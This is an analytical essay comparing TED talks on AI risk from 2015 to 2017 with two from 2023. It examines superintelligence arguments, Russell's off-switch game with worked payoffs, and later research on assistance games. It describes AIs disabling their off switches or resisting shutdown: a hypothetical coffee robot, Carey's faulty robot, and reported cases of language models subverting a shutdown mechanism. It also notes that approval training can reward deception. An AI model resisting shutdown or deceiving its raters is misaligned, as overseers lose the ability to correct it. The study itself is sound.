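# TED talks on AI risk: 2015 to 2017 compared with 2023

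## The talks compared and the ideas they rely on

TED is a media organisation that holds conferences of short talks and posts recordings online for free. In the first-wave talks, given between 2015 and 2017, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that machines more intelligent than people might be dangerous. A second group of speakers took up the subject at TED events in 2023, some months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the physicist Max Tegmark, who had spoken about AI at TED once before, in 2018, gave the two 2023 talks that dealt most directly with the end of humanity.

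The talks are worth comparing because AI changed a great deal from 2015 to 2023 while the publisher and basic format stayed the same. The talks can differ in how urgent the speakers thought the danger was, when they expected it, what they wanted done about it, and how much concern they could assume their listeners already had.

### TED and its events

TED began in 1984 as a single conference on technology, entertainment and design, and a nonprofit foundation now owns it. The flagship conference takes place once a year on the west coast of North America. According to TED's *Conferences* page, conferences last three days to a week and include more than 50 talks, and an in-house team of curators selects the speakers. People must apply and pay to attend. A place at the 2014 conference in Vancouver cost $7,500, according to Pique Newsmagazine's *TEDActive Whistler tickets $3,750* (2013), and a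 standard ticket cost $10,000 in 2019, according to Business Insider (2019). The audience in the hall is therefore a narrow group with many executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, and it does not represent the public that watches the recordings.

TED pays speakers no fee but covers their travel. It coaches them beforehand and asks them to condense their ideas into 18 minutes. The conference has no parallel sessions, so everyone hears every talk, and a speaker on AI faces many people who came for something else.

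TED selects talks again after the event, because it does not publish every talk given on its stage. It says that it tries to post talks that "will contribute to a productive conversation". It also fact-checks them. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who spoke at a TED event in 2023, recounts in *The TED AI Conference* that fact-checkers wanted copies of nearly all of his more than 25 references and refused to accept a preprint. Fact-checking can catch a wrong citation, but it is much less useful for assessing the forecasts that talks about future AI mostly rely on.

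Several kinds of event share the TED name:

- The main conference carries the year in its title (TED2015, TED2017) and covers all subjects.
- TEDSummit was a gathering for people already close to the organisation, among them past speakers, TED Fellows, translators and organisers of local events. It met in Banff, Canada, in 2016 and in Edinburgh in 2019.
- TEDWomen, which began in 2010, is a conference about women and girls "as creators and change-makers", in TED's description, though its talks range widely.
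- TED AI is a special event on artificial intelligence alone. TED (2023) announced the first one for 17 and 18 October 2023 in San Francisco, with Chris Anderson, the head of TED, as co-host and Sam and Walter De Brouwer as curators.
- TEDx events are local and independent. Their organisers work under a free licence from TED and plan the programme themselves.

The last distinction matters for Yudkowsky's talk, which he gave at the main conference. A TEDx channel on YouTube posted a recording early, probably by accident, and later removed it, so some people will have first taken it for a TEDx talk.

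### The six talks

Bostrom gave the first of the six talks, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015), in Vancouver. Harris gave *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016) to the smaller TEDSummit audience, and the recording has since drawn more than six million views on TED's site. The subject returned to the main stage with *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017) by Russell, who wrote the standard university textbook on AI and presented a line of research as well as a warning. Tegmark gave *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI* in 2018. Yudkowsky spoke at TED2023 on a few days' notice, and his opening words include "no slides, six minutes" (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*). Tegmark gave the last of the six talks, *How to keep AI under control* (2023).

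| Speaker | Profession | Title | Event | Filmed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Philosopher | *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* | TED2015 | March 2015 | 16:31 |
| Sam Harris | Neuroscientist and author | *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* | TEDSummit 2016 | June 2016 | 14:27 |
| Stuart Russell | Computer scientist | *3 principles for creating safer AI* | TED2017 | April 2017 | 17:35, with questions |
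| Max Tegmark | Physicist and AI researcher | *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI* | TED2018 | April 2018 | 17:15 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | AI safety researcher | *Will superintelligent AI end the world?* | TED2023 | April 2023 | 10:32, of which the talk is under six minutes |
| Max Tegmark | Physicist and AI researcher | *How to keep AI under control* | TED AI 2023 | October 2023 | 10:16 (audio edition) |

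Tegmark gave his second talk at TED AI in San Francisco, though it is easy to place it at the main 2023 conference, which also had a good deal about AI. The advance programme for TED AI lists him, and Topol, who spoke at the same event on 17 October, describes hearing him there. According to Topol, Tegmark told the audience that the dangers of superintelligence had turned out worse than he had projected five years earlier, the year of TED2018.

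TED's daily podcast carried Tegmark's first talk on 13 June 2018 and his second on 22 December 2023, each about two months after he gave it.

### Terms the speakers use

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) at TED AI as a system capable of all the cognitive tasks that people can do, according to Topol. Bostrom spoke in 2015 of "human-level machine intelligence", which the survey he quoted defined as the ability to do almost any job at least as well as an adult. The definitions are similar, but a machine with no body might meet Legg's and not Bostrom's, because it could not do physical work such as fitting a kitchen. Estimates of when AGI will arrive, called timelines, depend on which definition the forecaster uses.

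Superintelligence is a further step, in which a machine far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. A chess program does not qualify, however easily it beats every human, because it can only play chess.

The intelligence explosion is the idea that connects AGI to superintelligence. Designing AI systems is intellectual work, so a machine that does it as well as the engineers who built it could help to design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Machine ability might then rise far faster than it did while people were doing the designing. Bostrom called machine intelligence "the last invention that humanity will ever need to make" for this reason. But growth speeds up only if each generation of machines finds improvements faster than the remaining improvements become harder to find, and shortages of computer chips or the time that experiments take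 could slow the cycle. Someone can therefore accept that AGI is possible, and even near, without expecting an explosion.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people actually want. The vocabulary has changed over the years. Russell's term was "value alignment". Bostrom spoke of "the control problem", a broader term that covers confining a machine as well as giving it the right goals. He thought confinement would eventually fail, and put his hopes in a machine that shares human values. In 2023 Yudkowsky described alignment as shaping the preferences and behaviour of a powerful artificial mind so that it does not kill everyone. This is a much less demanding goal, since a system could achieve it and still leave people with a future that few of them would have chosen.

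Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all human beings. It is narrower than the risk of losing control, because people could lose control and survive. Bostrom compared humanity's position under a superintelligence to that of chimpanzees, whose fate depends more on what people do than on what chimpanzees do, yet chimpanzees still exist. TED's summary of Tegmark's second talk also separates the two outcomes, saying that experts fear AI "could disempower or wipe out humanity". Listeners can easily mistake a prediction that machines will take charge for a prediction that everyone will die.

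### What AI could do in each period

When Bostrom spoke, AI programs were strong only at narrow tasks. Researchers had largely moved on from expert systems, into which programmers enter knowledge item by item, to machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from data. His examples of machine learning were translation between languages and a system that could learn any game on the Atari console. The Atari claim was somewhat overstated, since the program DeepMind published in early 2015 was trained on 49 games, using the screen image and the score, and failed almost completely at a few of them. Bostrom also told the audience that AI was still nowhere near a person's ability to learn and plan across different fields. In March 2016, three months before Harris spoke, DeepMind's program AlphaGo startled people who knew the board game Go by beating Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest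 players, four games to one. But AlphaGo could not hold a conversation, and a TED audience had no way to try it.

By April 2023 audiences could try the most talked-about AI system in the world at home. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4, a more capable model for producing and analysing text, in March 2023. Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023) describes a live demonstration at TED2023 by the company's co-founder Greg Brockman. ChatGPT suggested a meal, used an image generator to make a picture of it, put together a shopping list on a grocery delivery service and posted about the result on Twitter. Cool Hunting reported from the same conference on a tutor built with OpenAI's technology that let students talk to a simulated Jay Gatsby. Unlike AlphaGo, these tools were general in that one system handled cooking, shopping and literature without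 separate training for each. They also made elementary mistakes, and the computer scientist Yejin Choi called her talk that week *Why AI is incredibly smart and shockingly stupid*.

The speakers of 2015 to 2017 had only narrow AI systems as examples, so they had to ask listeners to imagine a general one. The speakers of 2023 could point to systems people had already used, though they had no superintelligence to show either.

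### Limits of the comparison

Six talks by five people are too few to represent what experts believed in either period, and the speakers were not a random sample. Curators look for people who can hold an audience's attention, and they balance one talk against another. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also spoke at TED2023, recalled in *TED, AI, and the test of time* that the organisers had given time to AI's "darkest pessimist" (Yudkowsky), two realists (Choi and himself) and many optimists. Marcus was not a neutral judge of who counted as a realist, but his count shows that Yudkowsky's talk alone would give a false picture of the programme.

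The mix of speakers also changes from year to year. Axios reported in April 2024, under the headline *AI optimists crowd out doubters at TED*, that speakers at that spring's conference had mentioned risks only briefly. A different choice of speakers could explain this even if experts were no less worried than a year earlier.

The speakers also had unequal time on stage. Tegmark's first talk ran for over 17 minutes and Bostrom's for more than 16, while Yudkowsky spoke for less than six minutes before the host's questions began. TED's *Artificial intelligence* playlist lists Brockman's recording from the same week at 30:09, about three times the length of Yudkowsky's with questions included. If Yudkowsky left out an argument that Bostrom spelled out, he may have rejected it or not had time for it, and the transcript alone often doesn't show which.

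Readers can also mistake differences between the speakers for differences between the years. Yudkowsky told the audience that he had been working on the alignment problem since 2001, before any of the first-wave talks. A harsher tone in 2023 than in 2015 may therefore partly reflect TED's decision to invite him.

Tegmark is the only one of the five who spoke both before and after ChatGPT, so any change in his account of the danger cannot be due to a change of speaker. But he gave his first talk in April 2018, a year after Russell's and two years after AlphaGo's victory, so it reflects opinion just after the first wave and is no substitute for a talk given in 2015. He spoke at a general conference in 2018 and at an event devoted to AI in 2023. The 2023 audience had bought tickets to hear about AI, and Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had opened the day by arguing that it would not wipe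 out humanity. Tegmark could therefore assume more knowledge in his 2023 audience than Bostrom could in his, regardless of any change in public opinion between the two talks.

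## The 2015 to 2017 transcripts: Bostrom, Harris and Russell

The three speakers shared a worry but argued for it differently. Bostrom started from the evolution of the brain. Harris listed three assumptions and challenged the audience to fault one of them. Russell traced the danger to the way engineers define AI, and proposed a different definition. Each compared humanity's future position with that of an animal today. Bostrom chose chimpanzees, Harris ants and Russell gorillas. In each case the animals lose out, although nobody hates them, because people want other things and have the power to get them. The analogy is imperfect because engineers design AI systems, whereas gorillas' ancestors did not design humans. The speakers and their critics disagree mainly about how much control this gives the engineers.

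### Bostrom: from ape brains to badly stated goals

Bostrom began by comparing the brains of Kanzi, a bonobo that had learned about 200 symbols, and Edward Witten, a leading string theorist. In the transcript on Amara, a subtitling site, he calls them "basically the same thing", one a little larger and perhaps wired slightly differently. He reasoned that the differences cannot be very complicated, because only about 250,000 generations have passed since the two species' last common ancestor and evolution takes a long time to build complicated mechanisms. He concluded that relatively minor changes took one lineage from broken-off branches to intercontinental missiles, and that another change to whatever does the thinking could have equally large consequences.

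This step is weaker than it sounds. A human brain is roughly three times the size of a bonobo's, so the difference is not small. Witten also had language, schools and several centuries of written physics to work from. People with brains much like his lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone built a missile, so the change in the brain took a very long time to produce such results. A machine might not need that time, since it could start from the written record. Russell predicted in 2017 that soon after machines learned to read with understanding, they would have read everything people had ever written.

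Bostrom then argued that machines are not bound by the limits of biology. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches a billion times or more. Nerve fibres carry signals at 100 metres a second at most, while signals in a computer can travel at the speed of light. A brain must fit inside a skull, but a computer can fill a warehouse. The two speed ratios run into the millions, and these comparisons support the claim that the physical limits for machines lie far beyond those for brains. They are weak evidence of how fast a machine would think, because a transistor switching once does much less than a neuron firing once.

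He then described a scale of intelligence on which AI takes many years to pass the mouse and the chimpanzee, reaches the "village idiot", and passes Witten a few moments later. The gap between a dull person and a brilliant one looks wide to people but is small on the full scale. AI has not climbed the scale in that order. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol but could not cross a cluttered room, which was Bostrom's test for mouse-level AI. His description fits progress within a single skill better. AlphaGo beat Lee only five months after it beat the European champion, a much weaker professional.

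Whether a superintelligent machine is dangerous also depends on its goals. Bostrom asked the audience to forget Hollywood robots and think of intelligence as an optimisation process that steers the future towards a particular set of outcomes. A machine can be very good at this whatever the outcomes are, so high intelligence doesn't guarantee a goal that people would find worthwhile.

Bostrom's main example was a machine with the goal of making people smile. While the machine is weak, it does useful or amusing things. Once it is superintelligent, it switches to a more effective method, taking control of the world and putting electrodes in people's facial muscles to produce constant grins. A second machine, given a hard mathematical problem, turns the planet into a giant computer and has reason to treat people as a threat, because they might stop it. Bostrom called these cartoon examples. His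 general point was that anyone who builds a powerful process to maximise some quantity needs to define that quantity to cover everything they care about. A maximiser will give up any amount of what the definition omits for a small gain in what it includes.

The smile example also implies that engineers could learn little about later versions of a machine from good behaviour in early ones, because the weak machine and the strong one have the same goal and only the weak one behaves well. But the example depends on three conditions: someone fixes the goal in advance, the machine pursues it without limit, and the machine becomes strong enough to override everyone else. Bostrom hedged the last condition, saying that a superintelligence could get what it wants "at least in some scenarios". He did not discuss the first two, and Russell tried to remove the first with his proposal two years later.

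Bostrom did not expect confinement or an off switch to hold such a machine, so he thought safety had to come from its values. He called writing out a list of everything people care about, let alone in a programming language, "a task beyond hopeless". He proposed that the machine should use its intelligence to learn what people value. Its builders would motivate it to pursue those values, or to do what it predicted people would approve of. Bostrom was fairly optimistic that researchers could make this approach, called value learning, work. The main risk he saw was that somebody might work out how to build a superintelligence before anyone had worked out how to make one safe.

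Learning human values is the easier half of Bostrom's proposal. A machine clever enough to take over the world could presumably learn what people value by reading about them, but that knowledge would not make it act on those values. In Bostrom's proposal, its builders construct it to do so, but he did not tell the audience how. He also treated human values and predicted approval as alternatives, although they can differ. People sometimes approve of work that only looks good, so a machine that aims at approval has an incentive to deceive them. The learned values would also have to match people's own in situations nobody had yet encountered, which he acknowledged was one of the hard parts.

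### Harris: three assumptions and a calculation

Harris, in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, told doubters that they must find something wrong with one of three assumptions:

1. Intelligence comes from processing information in a physical system.
2. People will keep improving their intelligent machines.
3. Human beings are nowhere near the highest intelligence possible.

Harris supported the first assumption by pointing to the brain, which is made of atoms and thinks flexibly across many fields. People who believe that thought needs more than physical processes will reject this assumption, but few AI researchers hold that belief. To support the third assumption, he drew a line from a chicken to the mathematician John von Neumann and said that the range of intelligence very probably extends much further than anyone can now conceive. This too is hard to deny, since there is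 no reason to expect that evolution produced the best brain that physics allows.

The second assumption is the most open to challenge. Harris presented the future as two doors. Behind one, people stop improving machines, which he thought would take something like a nuclear war or a global pandemic. Behind the other, they continue until they build something smarter than themselves. But technologies also stall for other reasons. Supersonic passenger flights ended in 2003 because they cost too much, and most countries ban human cloning. Harris could answer that intelligence is worth far more than fast flights, which makes a halt unlikely but not impossible.

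Harris also said that the rate of progress doesn't matter, because any progress is enough. This is mathematically wrong. If a machine improves each year by half as much as it did the year before, it improves for ever, but its total gain never exceeds twice the first year's gain. Harris needs the stronger assumption that the improvements will add up to enough to pass the human level.

Even if all three assumptions hold, they imply only that superintelligence will arrive some day. The case for danger depends on a fourth claim, which Harris made separately, that the slightest divergence between the machines' goals and human goals could destroy humanity. He supported it with an analogy to ants, which people step over on the pavement but wipe out without a qualm when they want to put up a building. The analogy shows how a powerful machine could do great harm without malice, but it gives no reason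 to expect the goals to diverge. Bostrom's argument about badly stated goals gives a better reason to expect that.

Harris said in his talk that electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT would think about a million times faster than the people who built it. He calculated that it would do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work in a week, so a company or country six months ahead of its rivals would be at least 500,000 years ahead.

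Harris's sums are correct. A million weeks is about 19,200 years, which he rounded up, and a million half-years is 500,000 years. But circuits that are a million times faster don't necessarily make thinking a million times faster, because the time a thought takes also depends on how many operations it needs. Nobody knew how many a machine would need to match a researcher. A chatbot that produced 100 words a second would write about 150 times as fast as a person typing 40 words a minute, which is a large advantage but far less than a million. An owner could make up some of the difference by running many copies at once. A million copies working for a week would also do about 19,200 years of labour, but they couldn't match what one team does in 19,200 years if each result depends on the last.

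Research also has to wait for experiments. Cells take days to grow and clinical trials last years, however fast a machine thinks. Suppose a project takes ten years, five spent thinking and five waiting for results. If the thinking becomes a million times faster, the project still takes five years, so it only doubles in speed. If thinking takes up 90 per cent of the time, the project goes ten times faster, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. It can get close to a million times faster only if there is almost no waiting. That may be possible in pure mathematics and parts of programming, and a better thinker might also choose fewer, more informative experiments or replace some with simulations. The objection therefore limits Harris's figure severely in medicine or physics but much less in writing software, which is part of the work of building AI.

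### Two critics of 2017

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, published *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* in April 2017, the month of Russell's talk. He argued that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. In his view, every mind is a mixture of many abilities, and the human mixture is specialised rather than general. He saw no evidence that intelligence can increase without limit. He called the belief that more intelligence alone would bring rapid progress "thinkism", and argued that progress also requires experiments, since no machine could work out how to build a fusion reactor just by thinking about the existing data.

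Russell replied to Kelly in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that a machine could exceed people in every way that matters, and Kelly's objection would then fail even if intelligence has many dimensions. The machine would not even need to exceed people in all of them. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but this does not improve their position in the world. The reply seems enough to defend Bostrom's and Harris's conclusions, which need a machine that wins in a conflict of aims and do not depend on one number for intelligence. It does not answer Kelly's point about thinkism, which counts against Harris's figure of half a million years.

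Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, published *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* later in 2017. One error he described was judging a machine's competence from a single performance. A person who can label a photograph of people playing frisbee can also say what a frisbee is for, but a program that produces the same label may be unable to answer any other question about frisbees. Another error was crediting future machines with powers so far from anything existing that nobody can argue about their limits. He also criticised stories in which a superintelligence appears in an otherwise unchanged world. He expected less capable machines to come first and people to adapt as they encountered them.

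Brooks also doubted that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society to achieve a goal people had given it, yet not understand the trouble it was causing them. This directly challenges the smile example. Russell answered in the same book that the machine may understand the trouble, but if its goal leaves out whatever people are upset about, their distress gives it no reason to stop. His answer holds for a machine that maximises a fixed goal. Brooks's expectation of gradual change is harder to dismiss, because a series of smaller failures would give engineers a chance to learn, provided that weak machines fail in similar ways to strong ones, which they do not in Bostrom's example.

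### Russell: a robot that does not know what people want

Russell agreed with Bostrom about the fault and also used the myth of King Midas to explain it. He took his statement of the problem from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people should be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Russell added a second difficulty, which arises even when the purpose is harmless.

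Russell's example was a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. The robot works out that it would fail if someone switched it off because, as Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." So it disables its off switch and defends itself against anybody who interferes. It protects itself because almost any objective is easier to achieve while it is running, not because its designers gave it a survival instinct.

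The behaviour follows from having a definite objective, and Russell therefore proposed to change what AI researchers build. His three principles were:

- The robot's only objective is to achieve what people want, meaning whatever they would prefer their lives to be like. It places no value on its own existence.
- The robot does not know what those preferences are.
- It learns about them mainly by observing the choices that people make.

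The second principle changes how the coffee robot treats its off switch. The robot expects a person to switch it off only if it is doing something wrong. It does not know for certain what counts as wrong, but its objective is to avoid doing wrong, so it has reason not to disable the switch. Afterwards it can treat being switched off as evidence about what people want.

The third principle is hard to apply because people do not always choose what they want. Russell gave the example of Lee Sedol, who played a losing move against AlphaGo without wanting to lose. To interpret such a move correctly, the robot needs a model of human thinking, including its limits. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites work by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann for the stronger objection that people's behaviour reveals nothing about what they value without some assumption about how they are irrational.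 A record of lost games could equally come from a weak player trying to win or a brilliant player trying to lose. Observers assume the first because they already have a good idea of what people are like. Engineers would have to build that understanding into the robot or teach it from other evidence, and Russell accepted that this would not happen quickly.

Russell thought the conflict between different people's preferences was probably harder still. In one of his stories, an AI personal assistant delays the United Nations secretary-general's plane to keep its owner free for a wedding anniversary. In another, a household robot is so impartial that nobody would buy it. It refuses to cook dinner for its hungry owner and leaves, because people in South Sudan need it more. Russell presented both as problems still to solve, and his three principles don't specify how to weigh one person's wishes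 against another's.

### The off-switch game

Russell told the audience that he and his colleagues could prove a theorem that people are "provably better off" with a machine designed in this way than without it, but he did not show the theorem. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-authored, contains a result that fits his description.

The game has one robot and one human, and the robot aims to maximise value for the human. The robot is considering an action and is uncertain what that action is worth to her, though she knows. It can act at once, bypassing her; switch itself off, which by convention is worth 0; or defer, by announcing the plan and waiting while she either allows it or presses the off switch.

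In an invented example, the robot believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and -10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a human who never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Deferring is the best option, and it is worth 4 more than acting at once because the human prevents an average loss of 4.

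The main theorem generalises this. If the human is perfectly rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Decision theorists call this the value of information, since free and reliable advice cannot lower the expected value of a decision. It also follows that the human is "better off with the machine than without it", because a perfectly rational human who doesn't like the plan can always choose 0.

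People make mistakes, so suppose the human gives the wrong response with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 - p, and a bad one with probability p. Deferring is worth 6(1 - p) - 4p, or 6 - 10p, which exceeds the 2 from acting at once only when p is below 0.4. If the human presses the switch at random, p is 0.5 and deferring is worth only 1, so the robot does better to ignore her.

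The limit of 0.4 equals the robot's own chance of being wrong about the action. With equal stakes on both sides, a robot that leans towards acting should defer only as long as the human errs less often than it does. A more confident robot therefore tolerates fewer human mistakes:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Value of deferring if the human errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which the robot acts alone |
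|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 1% |

If the human errs one time in ten, the first two robots leave the switch alone and the last two bypass it. A robot that is 99 per cent sure behaves the same way whether it is right or mistaken.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more optimistic model of human error, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. If a person errs 27 per cent of the time over an action worth 10 or -10, the same formula gives an error rate of nearly 48 per cent when the stakes are 1, and less than 1 per cent when they are 50. This helps their case, because the robot then has most reason to defer to people on the decisions that matter most. But the model may not describe real people. A person facing a complicated plan from a superintelligent machine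 might have a great deal at stake and no idea whether the plan was good.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible does not solve the problem. In another version of the game in *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants, and it produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. If its designers exaggerate the uncertainty, the robot defers more readily but is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) uses different mathematics and similarly concludes that a robot that is too certain has less reason to let an irrational human switch it off, while one that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful.

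The game also has only one round and one source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that if the robot could learn about the human's preferences in another way, it might disable the switch, study those preferences and then decide for itself. Chris Anderson, the host, raised a related point when he asked what would stop a superintelligent robot from deciding that knowledge is better than ignorance and rewriting its own goals. Russell answered that the robot should learn more, and that it would become more certain only as it became more correct. In the game, the robot has less incentive to defer as it becomes more certain, so the scheme's safety depends on Russell's answer being correct.

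### When the robot's model is wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examined what happens when an AI system is certain but wrong. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the family of models that includes the off-switch game. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported the work.

In Carey's example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 if the person has one set of preferences and -50 if she has another, and the two are equally likely. There is a one in ten chance that the programmers have made a sign error, which makes the robot compute 54 where it should compute -50. The faulty robot rates the risky action higher whatever it estimates her preferences to be and whatever she tells it to do. The disaster happens in 5 per cent of cases and lowers the average value by 2.5. The other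 95 per cent of cases cannot make up for this, because no outcome is worth more than 2.

Giving the person a shutdown command does not help. The robot may correctly infer her preferences from her commands, but its faulty formula then gives it a stronger reason to carry on. The theorem does not apply here because it assumes that the robot draws correct conclusions about what the human values, which a robot with the wrong formula will not do, however much evidence it sees.

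Carey then tried the remedy that Anderson had suggested to Russell on stage, a hard-wired rule that the robot shuts down when told to. The person can first order the safe action, which a sound robot performs, and then order a shutdown, which stops a faulty one. The result is 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the tenth, an average of 0.9. The rule works until the robot finds a path on which nobody can give the shutdown command. A faulty robot then takes that path, and the losses return. Rewarding the robot for shutting down also fails. If the reward is large, a sound robot shuts down too and does nothing useful. If the reward exactly matches what the robot would otherwise have received, even a trivial benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make the robot avoid it.

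Russell had called Anderson's rule "a terrible idea" and asked whether parents would want a five-year-old to be able to switch off a self-driving car on the way to preschool. The objection is sound, but a rule that only authorised adults may stop the car would meet it. Carey's objection to Russell is more serious. People want a shutdown button for when everything else has failed, and the off-switch game gives them one that works if the programmers have correctly described the range of possible human preferences. Carey argued for a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers could rigorously verify, and which would work even if the rest of the system contained large errors. The robot would also need to have no incentive to remove the module. He thought researchers could probably describe such a system within Russell's framework, but he did not provide one.

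### From the game to language models

The chatbots of 2023 came from a different line of work, though it overlaps with Russell's. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a program called the reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The off-switch game is one form of a more general assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) treats methods like RLHF as special cases of the assistance game in which people act only to supply information about what they want.

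RLHF therefore contains a version of Russell's third principle but largely lacks the second. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), including Russell, note that RLHF rewards single answers that people rate highly, which discourages a model from asking questions or hedging. People can also be fooled into rating bad answers highly, which rewards deception. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that when the human is only imperfectly rational, a robot will stay under human supervision only if it explicitly represents its own uncertainty about what she values. A system that produces a single best estimate of her preferences does not meet this condition. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for robots that learn from the preferences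 people communicate.

For years researchers could solve assistance games only with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10^400, in which an assistant helps a player build a house in the block-building game Minecraft without seeing the plan. An assistant trained with a standard learning algorithm did almost nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong and each wrong block lost it a point. Their own method predicts the player's actions and goal separately and then plans ahead. A simulated player working alone completed 71 per cent of a house with 200 building actions. With the assistant, it completed 80 per cent with 158. Human players also needed fewer actions, and rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the others. Russell had described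 this kind of learning from correction. The assistant was not a language model, and the paper only sketches how developers might use the method to train one.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to language models. It describes a system, REVOIR, that decides whether to carry out an ambiguous request or ask about it first. REVOIR lists several things the user might mean, gives each a weight, and simulates how much an answer would improve its response. It asks only if the expected improvement is worth the bother to the user. The reasoning is the same as in the off-switch game, except that the system asks a person a question instead of letting them switch it off. In a test on planning household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for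 a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions as that model. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned. The users in these tests were themselves language models, so the figures may not carry over to people.

Newer models still tend to take instructions too literally. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight leading models 64 software and research tasks in which the user's instruction left out requirements that the model could have found in the project files. In one task, a user's checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The records show that customers have usually been charged already, so a literal retry charges them twice. The models' success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower than when they received full instructions.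 Telling them to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user wanted helped, but did not close the gap. The paper's distinction between an instruction and an objective is very close to Russell's second principle, although the paper does not use the assistance game to define the problem.

These experiments with Minecraft, clarifying questions and incomplete instructions measure helpfulness, and none of them tests whether a model lets itself be shut down. Benavoli and colleagues cite other experiments in which several leading language models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. They propose giving absolute priority to the instruction to shut down, so that no amount of success at the task could outweigh it. This is closer to Anderson's hard-wired rule than to Russell's reliance on uncertainty. They add that such a priority would be hard to learn from data on people's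 preferences, which developers use in RLHF.

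## The 2023 transcripts: Yudkowsky and Tegmark

Bostrom and Russell both worried that people would write goals down badly. In 2023, Yudkowsky said that the developers of modern AI do not write goals down at all and cannot tell what goals their systems have ended up with. Tegmark agreed that nobody should trust such systems with great power, but he thought people could manage without trust if they ran only programs with a mathematical proof of safety.

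### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky's first premise was that nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do. He called them "giant, inscrutable matrices" of numbers, which developers nudge towards better performance until they start working. A language model consists mostly of billions of such numbers, called weights. Engineers write the procedure that adjusts the weights, but not the rules that the model ends up following. If a chatbot refuses a request, engineers usually cannot look up a line of code to find out why.

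Yudkowsky's "nobody understands" is slightly too strong. Tegmark told his audience in October 2023 that researchers had found a map of the world inside Meta's language model Llama 2, as well as geometric patterns that represent truth and falsehood. But finding out where a model stores the location of Paris is much easier than finding out what it would try to do if it became far more capable.

The second premise was that companies will at some point produce something smarter than humanity. Yudkowsky asserted this without the kind of argument Harris had given.

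He then said that training a system on approval from people or other AI systems, as in RLHF, does not produce a mind that wants good things in a way that lasts once the system is smarter than its trainers. Approval only covers the situations seen in training, and a model could earn it there for many reasons. One skin cancer classifier learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer, because doctors tended to photograph suspicious marks with a ruler beside them. Researchers can catch that mistake by showing the classifier healthy skin with a ruler, but they cannot safely test how a superintelligence behaves when it is able to overpower them.

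Yudkowsky's last premise was that an AI capable of killing everyone will differ in important ways from the weaker systems before it. A method that worked on those systems may therefore fail on the first dangerous one, and nobody would survive to try again. His pessimism was about the number of attempts, since he accepted that people could solve alignment with unlimited time and retries.

Yudkowsky told the audience that they did not need to believe his detailed predictions, only to expect that things would not go very well on the first critical try. This makes his argument sound more modest than it is. Most first attempts in engineering have faults, but few of the faults are fatal. To conclude that everyone dies, he must also assume that the fault leaves the machine with goals that conflict with human survival and that people cannot stop the machine.

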